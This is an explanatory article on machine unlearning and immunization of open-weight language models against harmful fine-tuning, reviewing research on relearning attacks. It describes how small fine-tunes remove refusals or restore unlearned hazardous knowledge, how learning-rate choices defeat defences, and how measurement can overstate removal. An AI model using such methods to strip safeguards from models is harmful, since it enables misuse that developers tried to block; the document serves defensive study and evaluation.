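# Relearning attacks on machine unlearning as evidence on immunization against harmful fine-tuning

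## The two problems and how their definitions compare

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data or knowledge. Immunization trains a model before release so that later harmful fine-tuning fails or takes much more effort. Work on unlearning grew out of requests to delete personal data, and work on immunization grew out of worries about the misuse of models that anyone can download. Training a model a little further after unlearning often brings the removed knowledge back, and immunization is supposed to withstand this kind of further training. Whether unlearning and immunization are therefore the same problem depends a good deal on what each definition requires.

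A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the model some text, computes a loss (a number that is high when the model predicted the text badly) and changes the weights slightly to lower it. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of the change, the learning rate sets its size, and each change is called an update or step. Pretraining repeats this over a very large body of text and takes a great deal of compute. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a small, chosen dataset and takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

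Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model's weights and fine-tune them. Companies that keep their weights private sometimes sell fine-tuning as a service, but they can see the data and refuse the job. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control after release, so any protection must already be in the weights. The usual protection is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Harmful fine-tuning makes a released model do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives such changes to the weights.

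### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

An unlearning task splits the training data into a forget set, whose influence on the model should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model's performance should stay the same. The ideal outcome is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Papers call this retrained model the gold standard of unlearning.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, made the idea precise for neural networks. Write $D$ for all the training data, $D_r$ for the retain set, $w$ for the weights, $S$ for the procedure that alters them, and $f$ for anything an attacker might compute from the weights. The procedure succeeds against $f$ when

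$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w))\mid D)\,\|\,P(f(S_0(w))\mid D_r)\big)=0.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The definition compares distributions because training involves randomness. $S_0$ is some procedure that does not depend on the forget set. If $S_0$ does nothing, the right-hand side is the retrained reference model.

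Exact unlearning satisfies this for every $f$, since the altered weights follow the same distribution as retrained weights. Retraining is the obvious way to achieve this, but it takes far too much computation for a large language model, so approximate unlearning has a weaker goal. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe that goal as an efficient update after which the model approximates the behaviour of one retrained without the undesirable data. Recent work still uses this comparison. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) measures how far the unlearned model's output distribution on the forget set is from that of a model trained only on the retain set.

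The reference model still gets some of the forget set right. Golatkar and colleagues removed a hundred images of one class from small image classifiers. Models retrained without those images misclassified only 15.3 per cent of them on one dataset (celebrity faces) and 19.3 per cent on another (CIFAR-10, small photographs of objects and animals), because they had learned the class from its other pictures. An unlearning method that raised the error to 100 per cent would therefore not have matched the retrained models. The same can happen with hazardous knowledge, since a model may work out some of the answers from ordinary biology.

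Most approximate unlearning methods for language models train the model further. The simplest, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, so the model gives the forget text lower and lower probability. If continued for too long, this also damages the model's other abilities, so most users add a second term to the training objective that keeps the loss on the retain set low.

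Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers the likelihood of the forget text but puts a brake on the process. With $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability the current model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the same probability before unlearning, its loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

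where the average runs over the forget set and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Once the model gives a forget text much less probability than it used to, the ratio is near zero and that text stops pushing on the weights.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to later layers. RMU trains the model so that forget text produces activations close to a fixed random vector at one chosen layer, while retain text produces the same activations as before. The later layers then receive noise whenever the text is about the forbidden topic.

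Unlearning methods do not guarantee removal. A survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, sorts outcomes into three depths: behavioural suppression, where the model stops expressing the knowledge under ordinary prompts; attenuation of the internal representations; and true forgetting, which they equate with a model retrained without the forget set. They judge that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, and that no method they reviewed achieves it. They observe that gradient ascent moves the weights to a new state rather than back along the original training path, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

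Three datasets recur in the experiments. Two of them, TOFU and WMDP, test a model's knowledge. TOFU consists of question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors, and one standard forget set has 200 pairs covering ten of them. A model can learn about these authors only through deliberate fine-tuning, so a retrained reference model takes little compute to produce. WMDP is a benchmark of proxy questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The third dataset, BeaverTails, comes from safety research and is used to test whether a model will give harmful answers. It contains questions with harmful answers, and researchers use it both to attack models and to check whether an attack worked.

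### Where each line of work began

Relearning as a test of forgetting goes back to work on image classifiers. Golatkar and colleagues had no bound on how much information their baseline methods left behind, so they measured several properties of each altered network. One was re-learn time, the number of passes through the data before the loss reaches a fixed threshold when the network is retrained on the forgotten images. When they removed a whole identity from a face classifier, gradient ascent produced 100 per cent error on the forget set and 18.4 per cent on the test set, the same as the retrained reference model, so judged by error alone the network had forgotten perfectly. But it relearned the missing face very quickly. Networks treated with their proposed method, which adds noise to the weights that carry information about the forget set, took longer and came closer to a network that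 had never seen the images. A follow-up, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), uses re-learn time as a proxy for the information remaining in the weights.

Immunization grew out of different work. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed models that resist adaptation to a harmful task while staying useful for others, because licences and access controls fail once weights leak. In training, an inner loop simulated an attack by fine-tuning the model on the harmful task for several steps, and an outer loop then changed the starting weights so that the fine-tuned model would perform poorly on that task. Henderson and colleagues tested this with a very small language model on professional biographies, trying to block the prediction of a person's gender while preserving the prediction of their profession. Training with sixteen inner steps held an attacker to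 roughly the performance of a randomly initialized network, even though the attacker could take up to 1,000 steps and search over 50 fine-tuning configurations. An older method that only removed gender information from the model's representations had no visible effect after fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues distinguished their method, which optimizes for poor performance after adaptation, from others that optimize for removing information from the original model.

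*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that small fine-tunes remove refusals from safety-trained chat models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-chat. One of the attacks used dialogues that present the assistant as absolutely obedient. Harmless, commonly used instruction data also weakened the safeguards, though to a lesser extent. This seems to be the counterpart of benign relearning, in which training on harmless text that does not contain the tested answers restores unlearned knowledge. But the two effects may have different causes. The chat models had never lost their knowledge, so fine-tuning only had to stop them from refusing to use it.

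### The immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out what a defence must achieve to count as successful. The attacker has the model's weights, a harmful dataset $D_{\mathrm{harmful}}$ of prompts $X$ with target responses $Y$, and a budget of $T$ training steps, which is too small to train a comparable model from scratch. The attacker minimizes the ordinary training loss on that dataset. Let $M^*_{\theta[t]}$ be the immunized model after $t$ steps of the attack, $f$ a measure of harmfulness, and $\phi$ the highest value of $f$ that the defender will accept.

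Resistance comes in two strengths. Strong resistance means that harmfulness stays acceptable however long the attacker trains:

$$\forall t\in T,\quad f(M^*_{\theta[t]},D_{\mathrm{harmful}})\le\phi.$$

Weak resistance means only that crossing the line takes too many steps. They write it as

$$\max_t\; f(M^*_{\theta[t]},D_{\mathrm{harmful}})\le\phi,$$

which is loose as notation; the surrounding text makes clear that the defender wants the largest possible number of steps $t$ before harmfulness passes $\phi$, ideally more than the attacker can pay for.

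Stability keeps the model useful at release. For a capability measure $g$ and a reference dataset $D_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of harmless tasks,

$$g(M_{\theta[t=0]},D_{\mathrm{ref}})\approx g(M^*_{\theta[t=0]},D_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A defence needs to generalize because the defender will not have the attacker's data. If $D_{\mathrm{harm}}$ and $D'_{\mathrm{harm}}$ are disjoint parts of $D_{\mathrm{harmful}}$, a defence built only on $D_{\mathrm{harm}}$ should resist an attack that uses $D'_{\mathrm{harm}}$. The two parts may come from the same domain, such as different samples of toxic text, or from different domains, which makes generalization harder.

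Trainability means that harmless fine-tuning still works on the immunized model, in about the same number of steps as on the original:

$$\min_\theta g(M^*_{\theta[t_1]},D_{\mathrm{ok}})\approx\min_\theta g(M_{\theta[t_2]},D_{\mathrm{ok}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad|t_1-t_2|\le\epsilon.$$

Here $g$ behaves like a loss, so lower values are better. Rosati and colleagues make this condition optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune for anything is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. They add that such a model would give people innocent reasons to break the defence. Later work tends to include trainability in the definition. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes immunization as making a model harder to fine-tune toward a target task while preserving both its general capabilities and its ability to adapt to benign tasks.

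Rosati and colleagues' definition of resistance covers both attacks that train a model on a new harmful task and attacks that undo its existing safeguards. Undoing safeguards uncovers an ability the model already has, while a new task has to be learned. They also assume that the model initially performs poorly at the harmful task. Either refusal training or unlearning can cause this poor performance, so their definition includes, as a special case, immunizing an unlearned model against relearning what it lost.

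A small demonstration by Rosati and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge whether a model meets the resistance condition. They immunized Llama-2-7b-chat with a loss that rewards refusals and, with a small weight, penalizes the likelihood of harmful BeaverTails answers. The penalty amounts to gradient ascent, and the whole loss has the same form as an unlearning objective with a retain term. After 75 steps of attack, the average harmfulness score was 1.22 on a five-point scale, the same as before the attack. But the model was producing strings of disconnected words and had lost trainability. The attack also succeeded at a somewhat higher learning rate. Rosati and colleagues say that the experiment establishes neither strong nor weak resistance.

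### Recovery time, and how the conditions carry over

A single quantity makes the comparison with unlearning easier. Fix an attack $A$: a dataset, an optimizer and a learning rate. Let $\theta_0$ be the released weights, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ updates, and $\mathcal{L}_A$ the attack loss. Recovery time is the first update at which the attack loss falls to a threshold $\varepsilon$,

$$\tau_A(\theta_0)=\min\{t\ge 0:\mathcal{L}_A(\theta_t)\le\varepsilon\},$$

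and it is infinite if the loss never gets there. This is re-learn time counted in updates where Golatkar and colleagues counted epochs. If $\varepsilon$ marks the loss at which a model becomes unacceptably harmful, weak resistance against a budget of $T$ updates says that $\tau_A>T$, and strong resistance says that $\tau_A=\infty$.

Recovery time depends on both the model and the attack, so a defender who chooses the attack can greatly change the result. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked Llama-3.1-8B models that had been through various defences, varying only the learning rate, and counted the updates until accuracy on WMDP's biology questions passed 60 per cent. A model unlearned with NPO had not passed 60 per cent after 510 updates at the lowest rate, but took about 46 at a rate thirty times higher. In practice, researchers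 also tend to replace the attack loss with a test score, as here, because a model can lower its loss on the attacker's examples by memorizing them.

Resistance corresponds to robustness against relearning, but the required amount differs. Golatkar and colleagues defined forgetting against every function an attacker might compute from the weights, and "fine-tune on this data and report how long it took" is one such function. It follows from their definition that exact unlearning gives the altered model the same distribution of recovery times as the retrained reference model. So the requirement in unlearning is relative,

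$$\tau_A(\text{unlearned})\approx\tau_A(\text{retrained}),$$

while the requirement in immunization is a floor, $\tau_A>T$. Suppose the retrained reference model picks up the forget set in 50 updates. An unlearned model that also needs 50 is perfect as unlearning and worthless as a defence against anyone who can afford 51. A model that needs 50,000 is excellent as a defence and fails as exact unlearning, since an observer could tell from its stubbornness alone that something had happened to it.

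Henderson and colleagues used a different reference point, a randomly initialized model. They compared the blocked model with it under the same search over fine-tuning procedures, and called blocking ideal when pretraining gave the attacker no advantage. This requirement is relative, like the one for unlearning, but much stricter, because the retrained reference model in unlearning has still learned English and ordinary chemistry, which help it learn the material left out of its training.

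The two settings also differ in the attacker's data. In the benign relearning setting of Hu and colleagues, the data must not contain a direct answer to any test question, so that a correct answer afterwards counts as relearning rather than learning and is evidence that the model still had the knowledge. In the immunization setting, $D_{\mathrm{harmful}}$ pairs each prompt with the response the attacker wants, so success is weak evidence about what the model knew before. Only the speed of learning is informative, and only when compared with the speed of a model that never learned the material.

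Stability corresponds closely to retained utility, the performance that unlearning should preserve on the retain set. However, stability compares the immunized model with the original, while unlearning compares the altered model with the retrained one, which can perform worse than the original. In the face-classifier experiment, the original network had a test error of 10.2 per cent and the network retrained without one identity had 18.4 per cent, because the test set still included that person.

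Generalization corresponds loosely to tests on held-out facts. Rosati and colleagues (2024) separate the defender's data from the attacker's, whereas Hu and colleagues separate the attacker's data from the test data. In Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment, the attacker trains on question-and-answer pairs that never mention a certain book, and the model is then asked for that book. An unlearned model can do well on one of these splits and badly on the other. A defender's forget set may cover a domain so thoroughly that unseen attack data contains nothing new, yet training on a few of the facts may still restore many others.

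Definitions of unlearning usually have no counterpart to the trainability condition. Exact unlearning satisfies it automatically, since a retrained reference model can be fine-tuned like any other, and it is seldom checked in evaluations of approximate methods. But the condition is hard to reconcile with preventing benign relearning, which uses harmless text, sometimes general articles on the same subject as the removed knowledge. A biology teacher might fine-tune on the same articles. A defence that satisfied every condition would have to let the teacher's training succeed without restoring the removed knowledge, and it could not tell the teacher from an attacker by their data.

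### Four cases

Knowledge and the speed of harmful training can vary separately, which gives four cases.

An ordinary capable model already has the hazardous knowledge, and harmful training works on it quickly. In tests by Rosati and colleagues (2026), undefended Llama-3.1-8B answered 48 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly and passed 60 per cent within 10 updates at their highest learning rate. Chat models trained to refuse also have the knowledge, even if they won't share it when asked. Whether unlearned models have it is disputed. One model, unlearned with a method called ELM, started at 20 per cent, which is below chance, and passed 60 per cent in 20 updates at the same learning rate. It initially scored like a model without the knowledge but recovered like one that has it.

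A model can also keep its harmful knowledge and still resist fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues (2026) built a method, SpecDef, that multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices (roughly, how strongly each matrix stretches its input in its main directions) by a very large factor and inserts a compensating layer that cancels the change. The model computes the same function as before, so it loses no knowledge, but the loss surface around its weights becomes so steep that any learning rate large enough to teach it something makes training diverge. With a factor of one million, fine-tuning on BeaverTails collapsed at every learning rate they tried, which they count as a successful defence. They also prove that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by adding layers. SpecDef still immunizes the model, at least against ordinary fine-tuning, without unlearning anything,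 so anyone who finds a prompt that gets past the refusals has full access to the knowledge.

SpecDef also has a consequence for unlearning. If two models can give identical outputs on every input but respond completely differently to training, then matching the reference model's outputs, the measure of success in most approximate unlearning, does not determine what will happen under a relearning attack.

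The third combination, in which the knowledge is absent and harmful training is slow, is what people hope robust unlearning will achieve. The retrained classifiers of Golatkar and colleagues are a small example, since they took longer to learn the forget set than networks whose outputs had only been suppressed. Among language models, the closest example is a model whose developers filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data. One such model in the 2026 trial needed about 126 updates, compared with 10 for undefended Llama. However, the two models differ in more than the filtering, and the filtered model started at 41 per cent, well above chance.

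Last, harmful training can be fast even when the model lacks the knowledge. Henderson and colleagues discovered this by accident in the first version of their biography task, when a randomly initialized network learned to identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples, presumably by reading the pronouns. They had to replace all the pronouns before blocking the task could be meaningful. Similarly, if a short dataset contains everything needed to teach a harmful ability, even perfect forgetting gives no protection against an attacker who has that dataset.

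Together, SpecDef and the biography task show that neither definition implies the other. A model can meet the resistance condition without having forgotten anything, and a model with nothing to forget can still fail that condition after a short fine-tune.

### Five senses of "the same problem"

The claim that robust unlearning and immunization are the same problem could mean at least five different things, and it may be true in some of these senses and false in others.

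The claim that the two problems share a definition is false under the definitions above, for the reason just given. It could still be true in a restricted setting, where the harmful ability consists of knowledge that is hard to acquire and the attacker does not have the answers. In that setting, removing the knowledge achieves most of what a defender could want, and a long recovery time is good evidence that the knowledge was removed.

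In practice, relearning attacks and harmful fine-tuning are nearly the same. In both cases, someone fine-tunes released weights and checks what the model can do. Rosati and colleagues (2026) treat relearning attacks on unlearned models as the best-developed setting for testing resistance to training, and list them alongside harmful fine-tuning and the recovery of erased image styles. Nguyen and colleagues likewise present protection against relearning as one of three applications of a single immunization method. The two attacks differ in the data the attacker uses, so a successful attack supports a different conclusion in each case.

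Fine-tuning may undo unlearning and refusal training by the same mechanism, removing a superficial change that left the underlying knowledge intact. If so, findings about one carry over to the other with some confidence. But the number of fine-tuning steps to recovery alone can't establish this, because two models can recover equally fast for different reasons, one because the knowledge was only hidden and the other because the task was easy. Testing for a shared mechanism requires measurements of weights and activations.

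Probably the most important claim for a developer is that a defence designed for either problem also solves the other. The literature already partly assumes this. Nguyen and colleagues list RMU, an unlearning method, among defences against harmful fine-tuning, alongside TAR and RepNoise, which were designed to resist tampering. Whether the claim holds is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between the two directions. A method that slows all training might also protect against relearning, but a method that removes knowledge does not help against an attacker who only wants to undo refusals.

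Finally, neither defence can hold against an attacker with enough data and computing power to train a model from scratch, which is why Rosati and colleagues exclude that attacker in both papers. Against weaker attackers, the two defences may have different limits. By definition, unlearning can do no better than a retrained reference model, and an attacker who supplies the answers can teach that model like any other. Immunization has no such limit by definition. How far it can surpass the reference model is partly a mathematical question about how much anyone can slow training when the attacker can rearrange the weights first.

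## Experiments that restore unlearned knowledge with small fine-tunes

Fine-tuning an unlearned model can raise its test score by adding new information to the weights (learning) or by making information already there usable again (relearning). Both can produce the same score, so experimenters need another way to tell them apart. For example, if a model passes a test after being fine-tuned on the answers, this is almost no evidence about the unlearning, because a model that had never seen the material might have passed too.

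Early relearning tests did not always keep the answers to test questions out of the fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues point to *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), in which Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the first three Harry Potter books. Those books contain the answers to some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

The obvious precaution is to keep the tested answers out of the attack data. A model can sometimes work out an answer from related facts, so some researchers also choose facts that cannot be inferred from one another. The best check is to fine-tune a model that never had the knowledge on the same data. If that model's score stays at zero while the unlearned model's score rises, the difference must come from something the unlearning left behind.

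Speed of recovery is a weaker test of whether unlearning removed knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that it lacks a reliable baseline, because no one knows how many training steps recovery would have to take to show that the knowledge was gone. A method that only slows training, as SpecDef does, would also appear to remove the knowledge.

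### Withheld titles and names

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker has the unlearned model but neither the original model nor the whole forget set, and can fine-tune the unlearned model directly or through a paid service. For the TOFU experiment, they took a copy of Phi-1.5, a small language model, that had been fine-tuned on all of TOFU's invented authors, and applied gradient ascent to the 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten of them. Both the unlearning and the attack used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a few small matrices added to them.

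For each author, the attack data named one book and the test asked for the others. One author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, is supposed to have written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". Given the first title and asked to continue the list, the unlearned model produced "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of training on pairs that mentioned only the first title, it produced "Le Petit Sultan".

A control confirms that that title is hard to guess. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Phi-1.5, which had never seen TOFU, on the same attack data, and it never produced a withheld title. The unlearned model did so in 40 per cent of cases after 30 steps. This control is slightly weaker than a retrained reference model, which would also have seen the other 190 authors and learned the style of their invented bibliographies.

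With further training, the attack's success rate fell to 30 per cent after 48 steps and 20 per cent after 60, as the model began to overfit the attack data. For Al-Kuwaiti, it now produced "Promise by the River Algiers". Recovery exceeded 70 per cent when the model had been through only a few unlearning steps, and fell as the number of steps grew. These percentages are coarse because the test covered ten authors with two prompts each. They may also be a little low, because Hu and colleagues did not count near misses such as "The Whispering Heart" for "The Whisper of Hearts".

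The effect of depth may arise because deeper unlearning removes more of the knowledge, or just because it moves the weights so far that a short attack cannot bring them back. The TOFU experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

For the Harry Potter experiment, Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on text from the novels, questions and answers, and fan discussions. They then unlearned this material by training the model on versions of the text with the specific terms replaced. The attack data came from one of the books, without the sentences containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and the test was ten questions whose answer is Hermione Granger. Asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After 400 steps of relearning it answered "Hermione Granger", and after 1,600 it answered "Dolores Umbridge". Recovery again passed 70 per cent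 after shallow unlearning. In a variation, Hu and colleagues deleted only the first names Hermione and Ron, leaving the surnames, and the model produced both full names correctly.

Llama-2's pretraining data certainly included text about Hermione, so no version of the model without that knowledge was available for comparison. But the attack data did not contain her name, so the model can't have learned it from that data.

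Fine-tuning can also restore whole passages. Hu and colleagues trained a chat model to memorize an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, unlearned the excerpt, and then fine-tuned the model on machine-written facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that shared no text with the excerpt. They gave the model the first half of each of fifteen 80-word passages and compared its continuations with the book. The overlap fell sharply after unlearning and rose again after relearning, most clearly for models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO.

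### General text and hazardous knowledge

Most people who want hazardous knowledge from a model will not have any of the forget set. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested relearning from public information, using the WMDP benchmark and two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They first unlearned the benchmark's biology and cybersecurity texts from both models. For the attack data, GPT-4 wrote general background paragraphs on subjects from 15 WMDP questions and, in a second pass, removed passages that gave away an answer. The researchers tested the models on 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and a language model graded each answer from 1 to 10.

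The attack raised the average score of a model unlearned with gradient ascent from 1.27 to 6.2, close to its level before unlearning. Four other unlearning methods, including NPO, also failed to withstand the attack. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with LoRA unlearning, the original Zephyr scored 5.92. The attack raised the gradient-ascent version from 1.67 to 5.2 and the NPO version from 1 to 5.08.

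This result bears most directly on misuse, but its controls are weaker than those for TOFU. No model without the hazardous knowledge received the same fine-tuning, so only GPT-4's filtering supports the claim that the paragraphs contained no answers. The grades are also hard to interpret. Gradient ascent had reduced the model's answers to fragments, and almost any fine-tuning on ordinary prose will restore readable sentences. Some of the rise from 1.27 to 6.2 may reflect better English, since a grader that looks for relevant answers could give a fluent wrong answer a fairly high grade.

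RMU partly resisted relearning. Hu and colleagues could restore unlearned knowledge in RMU models without knowing which layer the method had changed, but the attack worked much better when they knew. The models easily relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues could not get them to complete sentences as they had before unlearning.

### A simplified model of correlated words

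To explain why training on one piece of text should bring back another, Hu and colleagues looked at how unlearning objectives treat a document. For a text $x$ of $|x|$ tokens (words or parts of words), most objectives have the form

$$L_u(x,w)=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=2}^{|x|}\ell_u(x_i\mid x_{<i},w),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $x_{<i}$ for everything before the $i$-th token, and $\ell_u$ for the penalty of the particular method. Each term makes one token less likely after the tokens before it. Nothing in the sum specifically breaks the association between one part of the text and another. A model that gets back the start of a passage may therefore get back the rest.

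They tested this with lists of common first names. Llama-2-7b memorized the lists, some of which contained the pair "Anthony Mark", and was then unlearned until it never produced the pair. The attack data consisted of the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared after it. As relearning lowered the model's loss on "Anthony", its loss on "Mark" fell as well. How often the model then wrote the pair depended on how often the pair had occurred in the original data:

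| Relearning steps | Pair occurred once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

An association that appeared only once in the model's training data did not return within 17 steps. If real knowledge behaves the same way, the more often a fact occurs in pretraining data, the easier it should be to relearn. Much hazardous knowledge is probably rare, but the WMDP results give little reason to count on that making it hard to relearn.

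### Facts that cannot be inferred from one another

Deeb and Roger begin with a definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to some question, treated as a random variable, $\theta$ the trained weights, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information has gone when

$$I(U(\theta),Y)=0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948, compared with a hypothetical world where the date was 1949. If a model were trained in each world and then perfectly unlearned the date, nobody could tell from a model's weights which world it came from. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

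Since nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They divide the forget set at random into two parts, $T$ and $V$, choosing facts so that knowing all the others gives no help with any one of them. The attacker gets the unlearned weights and $T$, and has to answer questions about $V$. A developer should then look for the procedure

$$U^*=\arg\min_U\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(\mathrm{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big],$$

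that is, the one that leaves the best possible attack with the lowest accuracy on $V$.

Deeb and Roger attack the unlearned model with plain fine-tuning on $T$. Because the facts are independent, they can train on many of them without teaching the model anything about $V$, and they used 628 questions for training and 157 for testing. The unlearning treated both parts alike, so if it only made the facts harder to reach, training that makes $T$ accessible again is likely to do the same for $V$. Any accuracy on $V$ well above chance must then come from information still in the weights.

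The experiment used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU (a general academic test), a reduced WMDP, and birth years of invented people. The reduced WMDP kept 785 of 3,260 questions, dropping apparent near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill, to make the questions independent. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain term) and training on incorrect answers. All three used prose statements of the facts, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions.

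Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For everything the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88 per cent with every unlearning method, provided the unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 per cent. The ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing already earns 25 per cent. If the original model scored 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 53 per cent, which is roughly four fifths of the original's margin over guessing and still implies that most of the knowledge remained.

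When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on retained material dropped to 25 per cent, fine-tuning still recovered much of the unlearned material. The need to keep the model useful therefore does not explain why these methods fail to remove knowledge. The result also suggests that the fall in recovery after deeper unlearning on TOFU may reflect the length of the attack more than what remained in the weights.

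Deeb and Roger tested the method with two controls. In the first, a model that had never seen the invented birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent on $V$ after training on $T$, which is not far above guessing for the best of several runs. In the second, they taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so they knew the facts were still present. They also trained the model to keep the birth years of other invented people, so that it could not block the whole subject. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35 per cent, and fine-tuning on $T$ quickly raised it to 83 per cent.

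The attack can still miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method blocked each fact separately, in a different part of the network, making the facts in $T$ accessible might not make those in $V$ accessible. So although high recovery shows that information remained, low recovery is only moderate evidence that it was removed.

Recovery was low with two of the methods for the invented birth years, which the model had learned by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. Gradient difference and training on incorrect answers gave recovery rates below 35 per cent, though RMU still gave a high one. Guessing gives a quarter of a perfect score, so the attack seems to have recovered little or nothing with the first two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make those changes easy to reverse. An earlier version of their study reported that the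 attack worked on these two methods. After a reviewer's question, they found that a few names appeared twice in the data with different birth years. Once they replaced the duplicates, the attack no longer worked on either method.

Every fact in the TOFU experiments comes from fine-tuning, which probably makes unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. Hu and colleagues still recovered withheld titles.

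### Shared topic or shared form

Until recently, the usual explanation of benign relearning was that attack data works when it shares a topic with the forgotten material. The BLUR benchmark (2025) supported this by sorting attack data into high, medium and low relevance and reporting that more relevant data led to more recovery. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two faults in the comparison. The datasets differed in size and training made a full pass through each, so the larger ones produced more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end missed the peaks.

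They repeated the experiments with the same number of training steps for every dataset and recorded the best score reached during training. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, twenty paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", a pseudo-Latin placeholder text, did about as well as passages about Harry.

Yoon and colleagues scored recovery by the overlap between the relearned model's answers and the original model's. This can overstate how much knowledge returned, because a damaged model that starts writing normal sentences again will overlap more with the original even when it gets the facts wrong.

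Their main experiment uses a stricter measure. They took a Llama-2-7b chat model trained on all of TOFU, unlearned the ten authors, and asked for each author's full name, counting an answer as correct only if it contained the name exactly. One set of attack data asked other things about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test, and came from the retain set. To measure similarity of form they used

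$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d_{\mathrm{Lev}}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d_{\mathrm{Lev}}$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one string into the other and $|s|$ is the length of a string. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions of the same form and 0.23 for those on the same topic. Yoon and colleagues call the shared property syntax, although an edit count picks up shared wording at least as much as grammar.

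Questions of the same form restored the names far more effectively than questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions of the same form worked within a few updates, while questions about the same authors brought back nothing, even with long relearning. The pattern held for NPO and for SCRUB, another unlearning method, which suppressed the names soonest and then lost all of its effect. This happened even though the questions about the same authors had to name them, as in asking where Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the questions of the same form contained none of the names.

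Yoon and colleagues also included the control that the earlier TOFU experiment lacked. They gave both datasets to a retrained reference model, and it produced none of the names at any point in 47 steps. The names that came back in the unlearned models were therefore left over from their original training.

Their explanation starts from how repetitive the forget set is. Question after question asks for "the full name of the author born in" some city, and the answers repeat the phrase before giving the name. Yoon and colleagues compared the model's average loss on these stock phrases with its loss on the names:

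$$\text{Loss ratio}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}.$$

The ratio rose during unlearning, so gradient ascent mostly made the model worse at the stock phrases and had less effect on the names. Training on other authors' names restored the phrases, and the model then produced the forgotten names again. In the unlearned models, the gradients from the two sets of name questions also pointed in similar directions, so training on one set changed the weights much as training on the other would.

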